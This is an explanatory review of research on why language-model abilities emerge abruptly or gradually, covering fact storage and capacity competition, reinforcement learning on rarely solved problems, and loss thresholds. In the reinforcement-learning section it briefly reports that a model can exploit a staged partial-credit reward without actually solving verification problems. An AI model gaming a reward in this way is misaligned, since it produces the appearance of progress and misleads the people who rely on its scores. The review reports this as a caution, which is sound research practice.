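Skills that need several parts can therefore improve gradually. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, performance on new chains improved almost in step with performance on the training examples when training covered nearly all possible chains. Ye and colleagues' models slowly extended chaining to new first facts, after improving faster on familiar ones. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a language model's accuracy on four-step questions rose over two rounds of training that used only two- and three-step questions, although two rounds are too few to show how smooth the rise was.

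The most important factor seems to be whether many combinations lack the same part. In Rydel's experiment, all 80 questions depended on the relative position of the two sets, so one fact was enough for all of them. For the small blue triangle, colour was the only property still missing. When each combination needs a different part, success can come gradually. Venuto and Venuto saw this when they gave only some of the withheld facts in the new format and the model learned to chain only some of them. In a larger version of the task, however, partial exposure did not help at all, so separate parts do not guarantee gradual progress.

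How suddenly a skill appears also depends on how useful each part is alone. In Minniti and colleagues' two-part tasks, one part helped even without the other, so the loss fell in two stages.

Answering questions that combine two facts requires both a procedure for chaining facts and many separate facts. The procedure is the same for every question, so a network could learn it suddenly, but an ordinary transformer can apply it only to facts that it has stored a second time, in its upper layers. Test scores would jump if all the facts tested became available there at about the same time. If the facts differ widely in how often they appear as the second fact in training examples, scores would rise gradually.

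## Made-up biographies and the learning of many separate facts

A network has to store individual facts before it can chain them. If separate facts accumulate steadily, scores on tests of knowledge should rise gradually, and the BIG-Bench team reported this pattern in 2022. Norelli (2023), a member of that team, writes in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* that as models grew, scores improved gradually and predictably on tasks that needed a lot of knowledge or memorisation, but rose suddenly at particular sizes on tasks with several steps or a brittle metric. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each. Scores rose steadily on questions from the Wikidata database (high "linearity") and suddenly on a test of modified arithmetic (high "breakthroughness").

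This pattern could come from the scoring rather than the kind of task, because all-or-nothing scoring has its largest effect on tasks with several steps. The pattern was also less clear when Wei and colleagues sorted BIG-Bench tasks by hand into those that jumped and those that didn't. Only two of the five keywords with the highest share of jumps concerned reasoning, and tasks labelled as logical or causal reasoning were not especially likely to jump.

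### Averages over many facts

As with the 500 parity tasks, many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth average if they come at different points. Suppose a test of facts has 1,000 questions, and each has a threshold size above which models answer it correctly. A model's score is the share of questions whose threshold is below its size. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 million to 1 trillion parameters, the score rises by 25 points with every tenfold increase in size. If they all lie between 10 and 12 billion, the score jumps from 0 to 100% within that range.

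For real facts, the thresholds differ widely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, the hardest of which includes the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Li describes accuracy within each tier as an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of model size, with the curves for rarer facts further to the right. The average of seven such curves is close to a straight line, and scores from 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, did lie near one (R² = 0.91). The design of the test contributed to this fit, because Li put 200 questions in every tier and dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right.

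### What it means to learn one fact

A network can also learn a single fact gradually. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about fictional entities, usually ten times at intervals of 100 steps. The probability of the correct phrase rose soon after each insertion and then fell until the next one, but part of each gain remained, and the gains added up. On a pass-or-fail question, the model's answer would still change from wrong to right all at once, when the correct phrase became more probable than any other.

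The forgetting suggests that a fact must appear with some minimum frequency in training to be learned. If each gain fades before the fact appears again, the probability the model assigns to it never builds up.

When a model "knows" a fact also depends on how it is tested. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. They then asked each model either to supply the answer or to judge whether a proposed answer was right. Every model learned to recognise correct answers before it could recall them. For part of the training, recognition was well above chance while recall was near zero. The training loss could fall steadily throughout without indicating when either ability would appear.

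Recognition probably comes first because it takes less information. A model that had learned only which country someone was born in could reject most wrong cities without being able to name the right one. This complicates the quantization model's assumption that a network either has or lacks each piece of knowledge.

Davidson and colleagues found an order similar to that in the controlled experiment when they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recognise nor recall the right values for the least-covered events. With more coverage they could recognise them, and with still more they could recall them. However, the researchers could only infer how often each event appeared in the training data, and a model might reject a wrong share price just by knowing roughly what prices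 were that year.

### Two bits per parameter

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measures how much a network can store by using invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. A random choice among D options carries log₂ D bits of information, so a birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries 16 bits and a birth city chosen from 200 carries 7.6. One person's details, excluding the name, total about 48 bits.

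After training on such biographies alone, with about 1,000 encounters with each fact, networks of all sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 encounters, they stored only 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 100 million parameters could hold the details of roughly 4 million people, and one twice as large could hold twice as many. This straight-line growth has no threshold in model size, although it looks like a late, steep rise when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

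*How much can language models memorize?* gives a higher estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter, from experiments on data with no patterns to generalise from. The two methods measure information differently, so the estimates are not directly comparable. Both treat capacity as proportional to the number of parameters.

This rule stopped holding when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much junk text. After 100 encounters with each useful fact, a network stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. More repetition largely solved the problem, raising the fraction to about three quarters after 1,000 encounters. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage also helped, cutting the loss from 20-fold to 2-fold.

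### A plateau while the recall circuit forms

Although the amount a network can store grows in proportion to its size, it can still start storing facts about individuals suddenly during training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on similar biographies and found three phases. The network first learned general statistics, such as which cities could be birthplaces. Its loss then plateaued at the best level achievable from these statistics alone, without information about any individual. Finally, it began to learn facts about individuals, and gradually learned more. The plateau appeared in the loss, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create it.

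The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people, so it ended after about the same number of biographies per person, however many people there were.

During this wait, the network develops a circuit for recall that works for everyone:

1. An early attention layer gathers the parts of a name at the name's last token.
2. Feed-forward layers use the full name to look up the stored details.
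3. A late attention layer picks out the detail that the sentence needs, such as the birthplace.

Until the late layer reads from the name, an error in predicting the birthplace does little to improve how the network processes the name, so the network has trouble linking the name to the birthplace.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this by saving a network's attention patterns at several points in training and making a new network use them from the start. Patterns from later in the plateau generally made learning faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained network, because they focused on the words that indicate the type of detail instead of the name. As in the experiments on neighbouring sums and bit maps, the network lacked the right attention pattern.

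The circuit, once learned on some people, also works for others. The plateau was shorter when some individuals appeared more often than others. When the network trained on a small group first and on everyone afterwards, it recalled more facts by the end. Even a test of pure facts therefore depends on one shared procedure, and near-zero recall early in training may only mean that the network has not yet learned that procedure.

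The plateau depended more on the data than on the size of the network. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that some jumps attributed to model size may occur because larger models are trained for longer.

### Biographies mixed with web text

To study training on mixed data, Gu and colleagues trained networks of the Pythia design, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on biographies mixed into web text. Most of the smaller networks trained on biographies of 320,000 people, each with five details. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. Training repeated the biographies many times but covered less than one full pass through the web text.

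In the first experiment, networks of up to 410 million parameters were trained on 32 billion tokens, of which biographies made up 10, 20, 30 or 40%. At each share, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain network size and then climbed quickly above 60%. Networks had to be larger to reach this climb when the share of biographies was smaller.

In the second experiment, the researchers kept the size fixed and varied the share. The results for 70 million parameters are averages over three seeds:

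| Share of biographies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% or 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.4%. The standard deviation between seeds was at most about 3 points, so this threshold did not depend on luck. When a 410-million-parameter network was trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, its accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. The thresholds also appeared in the held-out loss.

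Networks with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had a threshold, but they provide weaker evidence of a limit on capacity. To save computation, the researchers trained them on biographies of far fewer people, using only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively. That is much too little text to fully train networks of that size.

The smaller networks were large enough to store the biographies. Each person's details in this dataset come to about 46 bits, so 320,000 people take about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-million-parameter network could store 140 million bits, or nearly 40 million if the parameters that represent the vocabulary are excluded.

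Too little repetition doesn't explain the failure either. When biographies made up 20% of its training text, the 70-million-parameter network failed even after about 3,000 encounters with each one, three times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li had needed without web text. In their experiments, 1,000 encounters had also been enough when much of the training text was junk. The difference may be that web text, unlike junk, always contains something else worth learning.

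Longer training helped only when the biographies' share was fairly high. As the share fell from 80% to about 40%, the number of training steps needed grew in proportion to the biographies' rarity. Below that, it grew much faster. For shares r of at least 0.3, the researchers found that the steps needed for 40% accuracy were roughly proportional to e^(1.51/r). By this formula, reducing the share from 40% to 30% multiplies the training needed by 3.5, even though each biography appears only a quarter less often. At 25%, the steps needed were more than twice what the formula predicted.

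### Competition for capacity

Gu and colleagues explain these thresholds with a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packing a bag of limited size chooses the items worth most for the space they take. They treat a fully trained network as the best possible predictor that can store M bits. They then ask how much each extra bit lowers the average loss.

Let r be the share of biographies in the training data, and let p be how often a given fact comes up within them. Each bit the network stores about that fact lowers the average loss by r·p, until it has stored the whole fact.

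The value of a bit spent on web text falls as the network grows, because the most useful regularities come first. Suppose the loss on web text is A·M^(−α) plus a constant when the network spends all M bits on it. One more bit then lowers the average loss by (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1). Facts become worth storing only when

r·p > (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1),

which means that the network's capacity must exceed

M* = [(1 − r)·αA / (r·p)]^(1/(α+1)).

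Below M*, the network does best by using all its capacity for web text, so it stores no facts, even if they would easily fit. Above M*, it still uses M* bits for web text and uses the rest for the facts. If the facts contain H bits in total, the network has stored all of them once its capacity reaches M* + H.

The rise is sharp if H is small compared with M*. For 320,000 biographies, H is about 15 million bits. If M* is 140 million bits, an ideal network goes from storing none of the facts to storing all of them with only 11% more capacity. It starts storing them all at the same threshold because they are equally frequent, not because they are related.

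The measured rise was less abrupt than this ideal, partly because training stopped too early. At a share of 30%, the 70-million-parameter network scored 7.3% after 32 billion tokens but passed 40% when training continued.

### Testing the power law

When the share of biographies is small, a model learns a single fact only if the fact's frequency in the whole training text exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/M^(α+1). To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared with different frequencies and looked for the first group on which accuracy fell below 80%.

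They estimated α separately, from how the loss on web text fell with model size, and got 0.28. This predicts an exponent of 1.28, and they measured 1.15. Doubling the number of parameters should therefore let a network learn facts that are 2.4 times rarer, and the measured factor was 2.2. This is good agreement for a theory that includes nothing about training except capacity.

The same experiment shows how competition for capacity can produce gradual learning. The frequency of the k-th group was proportional to k^(−1.5), so the number of groups above the threshold grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.15/1.5, or about 0.77. Doubling the number of parameters puts about 1.7 times as many groups above the threshold, with no jump at any particular size.

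Evidence from existing language models supports the same conclusion but is less specific. Gu and colleagues took about 14,000 questions based on Wikidata and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. In the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the popularity a fact needed to be learned fell roughly as a power of model size, though the rate differed between families. Any theory in which larger models learn rarer facts would predict something similar.

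If a model must see each fact with some minimum frequency to learn it, removing some of the people while keeping the total share of biographies the same should help, because the remaining people come up more often. The researchers ran this more demanding test on a model with 410 million parameters, keeping the share of biographies at 20%.

| People kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 (all) | 0.4% |
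| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

The accuracies appear to be shares of all 1.28 million people, since the last figure is just below the 25% that remained in the data. When the researchers discarded almost half of the biographies, the network therefore learned roughly half a million, up from almost none.

The position of this jump also fits the theory, in which the threshold share is proportional to the number of people. With 1.28 million people, the threshold was between 30% and 40%, so at a share of 20%, a network should be able to learn at most 640,000 to 850,000 people. The actual limit was between 720,000 and 800,000. The researchers ran each of these experiments only once, but a jump of nearly 40 points is far larger than the differences between seeds in the smaller network.

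They also rewrote real Wikipedia biographies in a compact format and added these versions to the training text, so that each fact took fewer tokens and could appear more often. With the share of biographies fixed at 10%, this increased the number of facts learned up to 20-fold.

### One algorithm under the same competition

To compare learning facts with learning an algorithm, Gu and colleagues trained the same kind of network to calculate the slope of a line through two points. They took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples, and mixed the collection with ordinary web text. The coordinates ran from 0 to 99, which gives 99 million possible problems. A typical network saw fewer than 4% of them but still solved 60% of randomly chosen problems, so it had learned an algorithm.

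As with the biographies, accuracy stayed near zero until the network was large enough, or the mathematical collection made up enough of the text, and then rose quickly. The researchers found the same pattern for a second task, picking the largest of 30 numbers. There are 10^60 possible lists, so the network cannot memorise the answers.

The two tasks needed very different amounts of data, however. A 70-million-parameter network learned to find the largest number with 60% accuracy from fewer than 3,500 different examples, which made up less than one token in 10,000 of its training text. A network of the same size learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up one token in five.

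Competition for capacity can explain this gap. Each person's biography supplied only one token in 1.6 million, and tokens about one person didn't help the network learn about the others. Every example of finding a maximum trained the same procedure, so that procedure came up as much as 160 times as often as any one biography. The relevant frequency is how often each thing the network has to store comes up in training, and an algorithm counts as one thing however many problems it solves.

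The evidence that capacity causes the threshold is weaker for algorithms. The mathematical derivation covers facts that a network can store bit by bit, but part of a procedure may be useless without the rest. Both tasks also require several written steps, and the researchers scored only the final answer, so all-or-nothing scoring could have made the rise steeper. The delay might also come from the time the network takes to find the right attention pattern.

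Removing data could help separate these explanations. Using fewer people, with the total share of examples held constant, helped the network learn facts. Using fewer different slope problems should not bring the procedure closer to its threshold, because each problem already trains the whole procedure. It might even do harm by making the examples easier to memorise.

### When facts arrive together

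The shape of the curve therefore depends on what the facts compete with and how much their frequencies differ.

| Training material | Expected change as the network grows |
|---|---|
| Equally common facts alone | Knowledge grows in proportion to size |
| Equally common facts with web text | Almost nothing, then most facts together |
| Facts of very different frequency with web text | Common facts first, then rarer ones |
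| Examples of one algorithm with web text | Almost nothing, then most problems, including new ones |

These expectations apply to networks that have trained long enough to form a recall circuit. A network must form this circuit before it can recall the facts, even when the facts are equally common and the training data contains no web text. This delay is more like what happens when a network learns an algorithm.

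Most real knowledge belongs in the third row, which explains the smooth curves on BIG-Bench's knowledge tasks. Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be harder to see in a source like Wikipedia, where facts differ in frequency and difficulty. Jumps are most likely to be found in a large set of uniform records, such as a product catalogue in which every item appears about equally often. A developer who tested such a catalogue on a small model might wrongly conclude that it would be useless for a large one.

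A sudden jump in performance can look identical on a plot whether a network has learned many separate facts or an algorithm. Questions outside the training data distinguish the two, because only an algorithm carries over to new cases. A network that has memorised facts may still guess at the answers to such questions. Zucchet and colleagues found that their network began to give confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people at the same time as it learned facts about familiar ones.

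Li separates procedural skills, which better training methods have let developers fit into ever smaller models, from rare facts, which a model can't work out and has to store. Across 100 open models with known release dates, and after allowing for model size, accuracy on rare and common facts together rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the model size needed for factual knowledge had shrunk as quickly as the size needed for general benchmark performance, the increase would have been 1.29 points a month. The model size needed for a given algorithm can therefore fall from one year to the next, while the size needed for a given stock of obscure facts stays about the same.

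## Reinforcement learning on problems a model almost never solves

In the experiments so far, every training example came with the right answer, but in reinforcement learning the model has to produce the answer itself. It makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers. In the usual version for mathematics and programming, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. Training then raises the probability of the rewarded attempts. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce, but each success makes the next more likely, so the success rate can stay flat for many training steps and then jump.

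### From one success in a thousand to nine in ten

Suppose the model makes a single choice and is right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a number that training can change. The average reward is then p. The basic policy-gradient rule changes z in proportion to the slope of the average reward, so dz/dt = dp/dz = p(1 − p). Since p itself changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of z,

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

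One factor of p arises because a model that rarely succeeds rarely earns a reward. The other arises because a small change in z hardly affects a probability that is close to zero. Solving the equation gives these times:

| Starting success rate | Time to reach 10% | Further time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 27 |
| 1% | 95 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 27 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 27 |

When the starting success rate is low, the wait is roughly 1 divided by that rate. In the third row, half of the 1,000 units pass before the success rate doubles to 0.2%. A model that starts at 5% has no real plateau. A low start lengthens the wait far more here than in the two-weight model of sparse parity, where the wait grew only with the logarithm of the starting value.

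Most experiments on language models use GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same problem and divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of the rewards. Dividing by the spread magnifies rare successes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive that GRPO changes both exponents from 2 to 3/2. Starting from a success rate of 0.1%, the wait is then 58 units and the rise takes 11, so the jump remains but is less extreme. Under either rule, a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

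### What the equation leaves out

The equation describes averages, but training makes a limited number of attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time, so luck affects when the success rate starts to rise. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) offers an example from agents that don't use language. It used 14 or 15 seeds per setting and treats the timing of the jumps as random. In one setting, some runs skipped a stage that others went through.

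The checker can also make mistakes. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers and the model is right 0.1% of the time, about ten out of eleven rewards go to wrong answers. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the model still learns, but more slowly, as long as the checker is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. They found the same boundary in experiments on Python programming.

A lucky guess can earn a reward too, and reinforcing it may teach the model nothing about the next problem. The equation doesn't capture this because it has only one problem and one right choice. Success on one problem helps with others only if the same method solves them. Suppose a model had to learn the birth dates of invented people from reward alone, choosing from 67,200 possible dates. It would need tens of thousands of guesses to get one person right, and that success wouldn't help with the next person.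 A jump on a whole test is therefore much more likely when one procedure solves all the problems than when each needs a separate fact.

Finally, the equation doesn't account for partial credit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning, reports that the most common recurring failure was an all-or-nothing reward that gave training no direction, and that the remedy was a reward that rose by degrees. But partial credit can be misleading. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model's average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 in 430 steps. The paper cautions that this increase alone doesn't establish better verification, because a model can exploit a staged reward without solving the problem.

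### A jump on puzzles the model had never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used partial credit to get a model to start learning a task that had seemed out of reach. They built DELTA, a set of programming problems grouped into families. The main experiment used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories so that it could not have appeared in the models' training data. In the family called HAS, a factory must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

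Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. Training it with an all-or-nothing reward did not help. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. This score levelled off after about 100 steps, when the model still produced almost no complete solutions. After they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

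The equation predicts this shape for a very low but non-zero start. Each training step used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 problems. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded after the warm-up, there would have been about one success every 13 steps. Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but strictly it isn't, because the model had not first mastered its training problems.

They saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-parameter model on HAS and with the Qwen model on two other groups of problems. The settings they list use a single seed, so it is unclear how much the timing of the jumps varies. Warm-up also failed on one harder Manufactoria family, where partial credit rose a little but the model still produced no complete solutions.

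Training on a related family of problems sometimes worked as a substitute for partial credit. After some basic puzzles, a model that practised matching colour patterns mastered HAS almost completely. Practice on reading the tape as a binary number did not have this effect, although the two families were about equally hard. An easier problem evidently helps only if it shares part of its method with the harder one.

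To test transfer, the researchers trained the Qwen model to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon. The untrained model could already solve some of the easiest problems, so training needed no warm-up. Success on the training problems still jumped, to about 70% near step 200. The trained model solved 50–75% of slightly harder problems but under 10% of much harder ones. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features that had appeared only separately in training, such as gravity and a moving container. It solved almost none of the special cases in which the ball's path repeats exactly.

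### When easier problems remove the plateau

Reward curves can also rise smoothly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains both smooth and sudden rises with a theory of problems that need L consecutive steps. Its simplified transformer can already carry out any single step, but has to learn which instruction to attend to at each point. If it trains only on long problems, the initial learning signal shrinks exponentially with L.

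Training on a mixture of lengths avoids this. In the theory, each length is R times the one before. When R is small, progress on one length lets the model start learning the next before it has mastered the first, and the plateaus are much shorter. When R is large, reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. The model still improves during that time, because training on the shorter problems keeps sharpening its attention even after reward on them has levelled off.

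Huang and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the lengths in the training mixture were closely spaced, the models progressed steadily from easy problems to hard ones. When the lengths were widely spaced, success on the longer numbers stayed near zero for long periods and then jumped, or never rose. Success on the same task can therefore jump or climb gradually, depending on which other problems the model trains on.

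A plateau does not always end in a jump. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) attributes the model's plateaus usually to problems that were too easy or effectively impossible, or to flaws in the checker or the data. It describes adding training steps alone as an inefficient remedy.

### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Composition is a natural test for reward training, because a model may know every part and still almost never combine them correctly. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing the vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. The researchers first fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct worked solutions for single functions. They then trained it on chains of two functions with an all-or-nothing reward, and tested it on chains of functions that this second stage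 had left out.

Accuracy on the held-out functions reached 64% for chains of two. It rose from 5% to about 30% for chains of three and from 1% to 15% for chains of four, although the reward training included no chains that long. Reward training on single functions alone left accuracy near zero on chains of three or more. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to two-function problems led to only 15% accuracy on chains of two and at most 2.6% on chains of three.

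The model learned without partial credit. The researchers discarded any problem that the model solved on all 16 attempts or on none, so it must have solved some two-function problems part of the time from early on.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers, and 35% after reward training on string chains. A model without the basic skills failed completely.

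Other studies also suggest that the reward has to cover combined tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by reward on separate mathematical skills could rarely combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills helps little with combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Success rates this high provide little evidence about problems a model almost never solves.

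Where successes are rarer, training with reward alone has often failed. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, a model trained this way on chains of four string functions stayed below 3%. After training on worked examples of chains, the model scored about 40%, and reward training then raised this to 50%. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts. Reward training helped a lot if the model had already been trained on worked examples with two parts, but not at all if it had been trained only on single problems.

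Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the string experiment. The starting success rate may explain part of the difference. Yuan's model could already solve some chains, so reward training had successes to reinforce. Nobody has yet tested this by varying the starting rate while keeping the task the same.

### A new ability or a rare one made common

Researchers disagree about whether reward training creates abilities or makes rare ones frequent. The usual test, called pass@k, gives the original model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

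| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 72% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 10% |

A score of zero doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. The practical question is whether the original model succeeds often enough for anyone to find a success.

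*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes the sceptical case. It compared models before and after reward training on many standard benchmarks, and concluded that the original models could already produce all the correct lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Training made a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve given many attempts. This supports the view that reward training amplifies existing abilities, at least on problems that resemble a model's earlier training data.

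Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern on their easy problems, where extra attempts let the original model catch up. On longer chains, extra attempts widened the gap between the original and trained models. For chains of five functions, it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Before reward training, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the chain altogether. Afterwards none did, and most failures came from errors in a single function. This supports the view that the model gained a new ability to combine functions it had already learned.

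*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model a new ability. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch to shorten strings by fixed rules, so they knew all its training data. It solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one valid step, which its original training data never showed.

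This improvement was gradual. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. The training mixture included many easier problems, which probably helped make the improvement gradual.

Abdulsalam and colleagues obtained a similar result with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that simplified logic circuits. In 7 of 9 circuits, the model correctly applied a kind of shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required. In both experiments, however, the hard problems were hard because step-by-step solutions exceeded the limit on output length. Reward training gave the models a shorter method, but the original models might have solved more of these problems with a higher limit.

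Two other experiments support amplification. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model two methods for arithmetic modulo 11, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Reward training raised its accuracy on longer problems from 47% to 96%, mainly because the model learned which method suited which problem. A model that knew only the forward method stayed at 11% on problems that called for the backward one. Random guessing among the 11 possible answers is right 9% of the time, so most of this model's successes were probably guesses, which gave training no method to reinforce.

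In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) trained models to write short programs that transform coloured grids. Reward training never got a model that had studied only one-step examples to write two-step programs. In models that had studied two-step examples, it raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by 2.1 percentage points, but the gain disappeared at 256 attempts or more. Success on three- and four-step programs did not improve.

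The Manufactoria jump is harder to classify. The original model solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem, but a model that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving each problem on any attempt would have a 28% chance of scoring zero on 100 problems. The original model may therefore have been able to solve some problems very rarely. Even so, training with the all-or-nothing reward failed until partial credit had changed the model, so amplifying existing solutions was not enough in practice. The warm-up with partial credit made complete solutions frequent enough to find, and the later jump is consistent with training then amplifying those rare solutions.

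## Open mathematics problems and the loss thresholds of large models

Reward training works best on problems that the pretrained model already solves occasionally, so its results depend partly on how good that model is. Developers usually judge a pretrained model by its loss on held-out text. In November 2026, OpenAI linked this loss to a jump in its models' abilities, when they began to solve open mathematics problems. The idea that abilities appear at particular values of the loss is older, and the best-controlled evidence for it comes from much smaller models.

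### One curve for models of different sizes

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 language models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All the models had the same design and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and learned from the same mix of English and Chinese text. The researchers trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. They used 12 tests, half in English and half in Chinese.

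When the researchers plotted scores against computation, models of different sizes followed different curves. When they plotted scores against training loss, the curves merged into one for each test. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large model trained on less. Two such models had about the same scores, despite large differences in their numbers of parameters and training tokens.

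The curves merge only because the models learned from the same text. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular test. If models learn the contents of the text in roughly the same order, the average shows how far each has got. Models trained on a different mixture of text could have the same average loss but different abilities. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which, when the training text changed, a lower loss did not always mean better learning from examples in the prompt.

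On eight of the tests, including two of plain factual questions, one in English and one in Chinese, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, the school word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The paper calculates loss with natural logarithms, so a loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 11%. The 28 shorter runs all stayed close to guessing on these four tests, so the evidence for where the rise begins comes from the three long runs.

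A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. When the number of training tokens is fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters is approximately

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the floor and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears only when the loss is below η, the model needs at least N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. For an illustrative α of 0.1, reducing the part of the loss above the floor by 10% takes 2.9 times as many parameters. Small differences in loss can therefore represent large differences in scale. The formula converts one threshold into another, but it doesn't explain why there is a threshold at all.

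### What counts as progress on a continuous metric

Du and colleagues checked whether pass-or-fail grading had created the flat stretch. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability each model assigned to the correct option, and then using the Brier score summed over all four options. Both metrics became better than chance at about the same loss as accuracy did.

The Brier score (lower is better) had also improved before that point, but a model can improve this score without learning anything about the questions. A model that is always certain of option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, so it averages 1.5 if A is right a quarter of the time. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score just by no longer favouring one letter. Until the loss reached 2.2, the models scored no better than 0.75.

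This also responds to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who made LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score. Du and colleagues argue that only the largest model did better than guessing on those four tasks, so there was still a threshold. Their reply is tentative because they had to infer how the earlier study scaled its scores.

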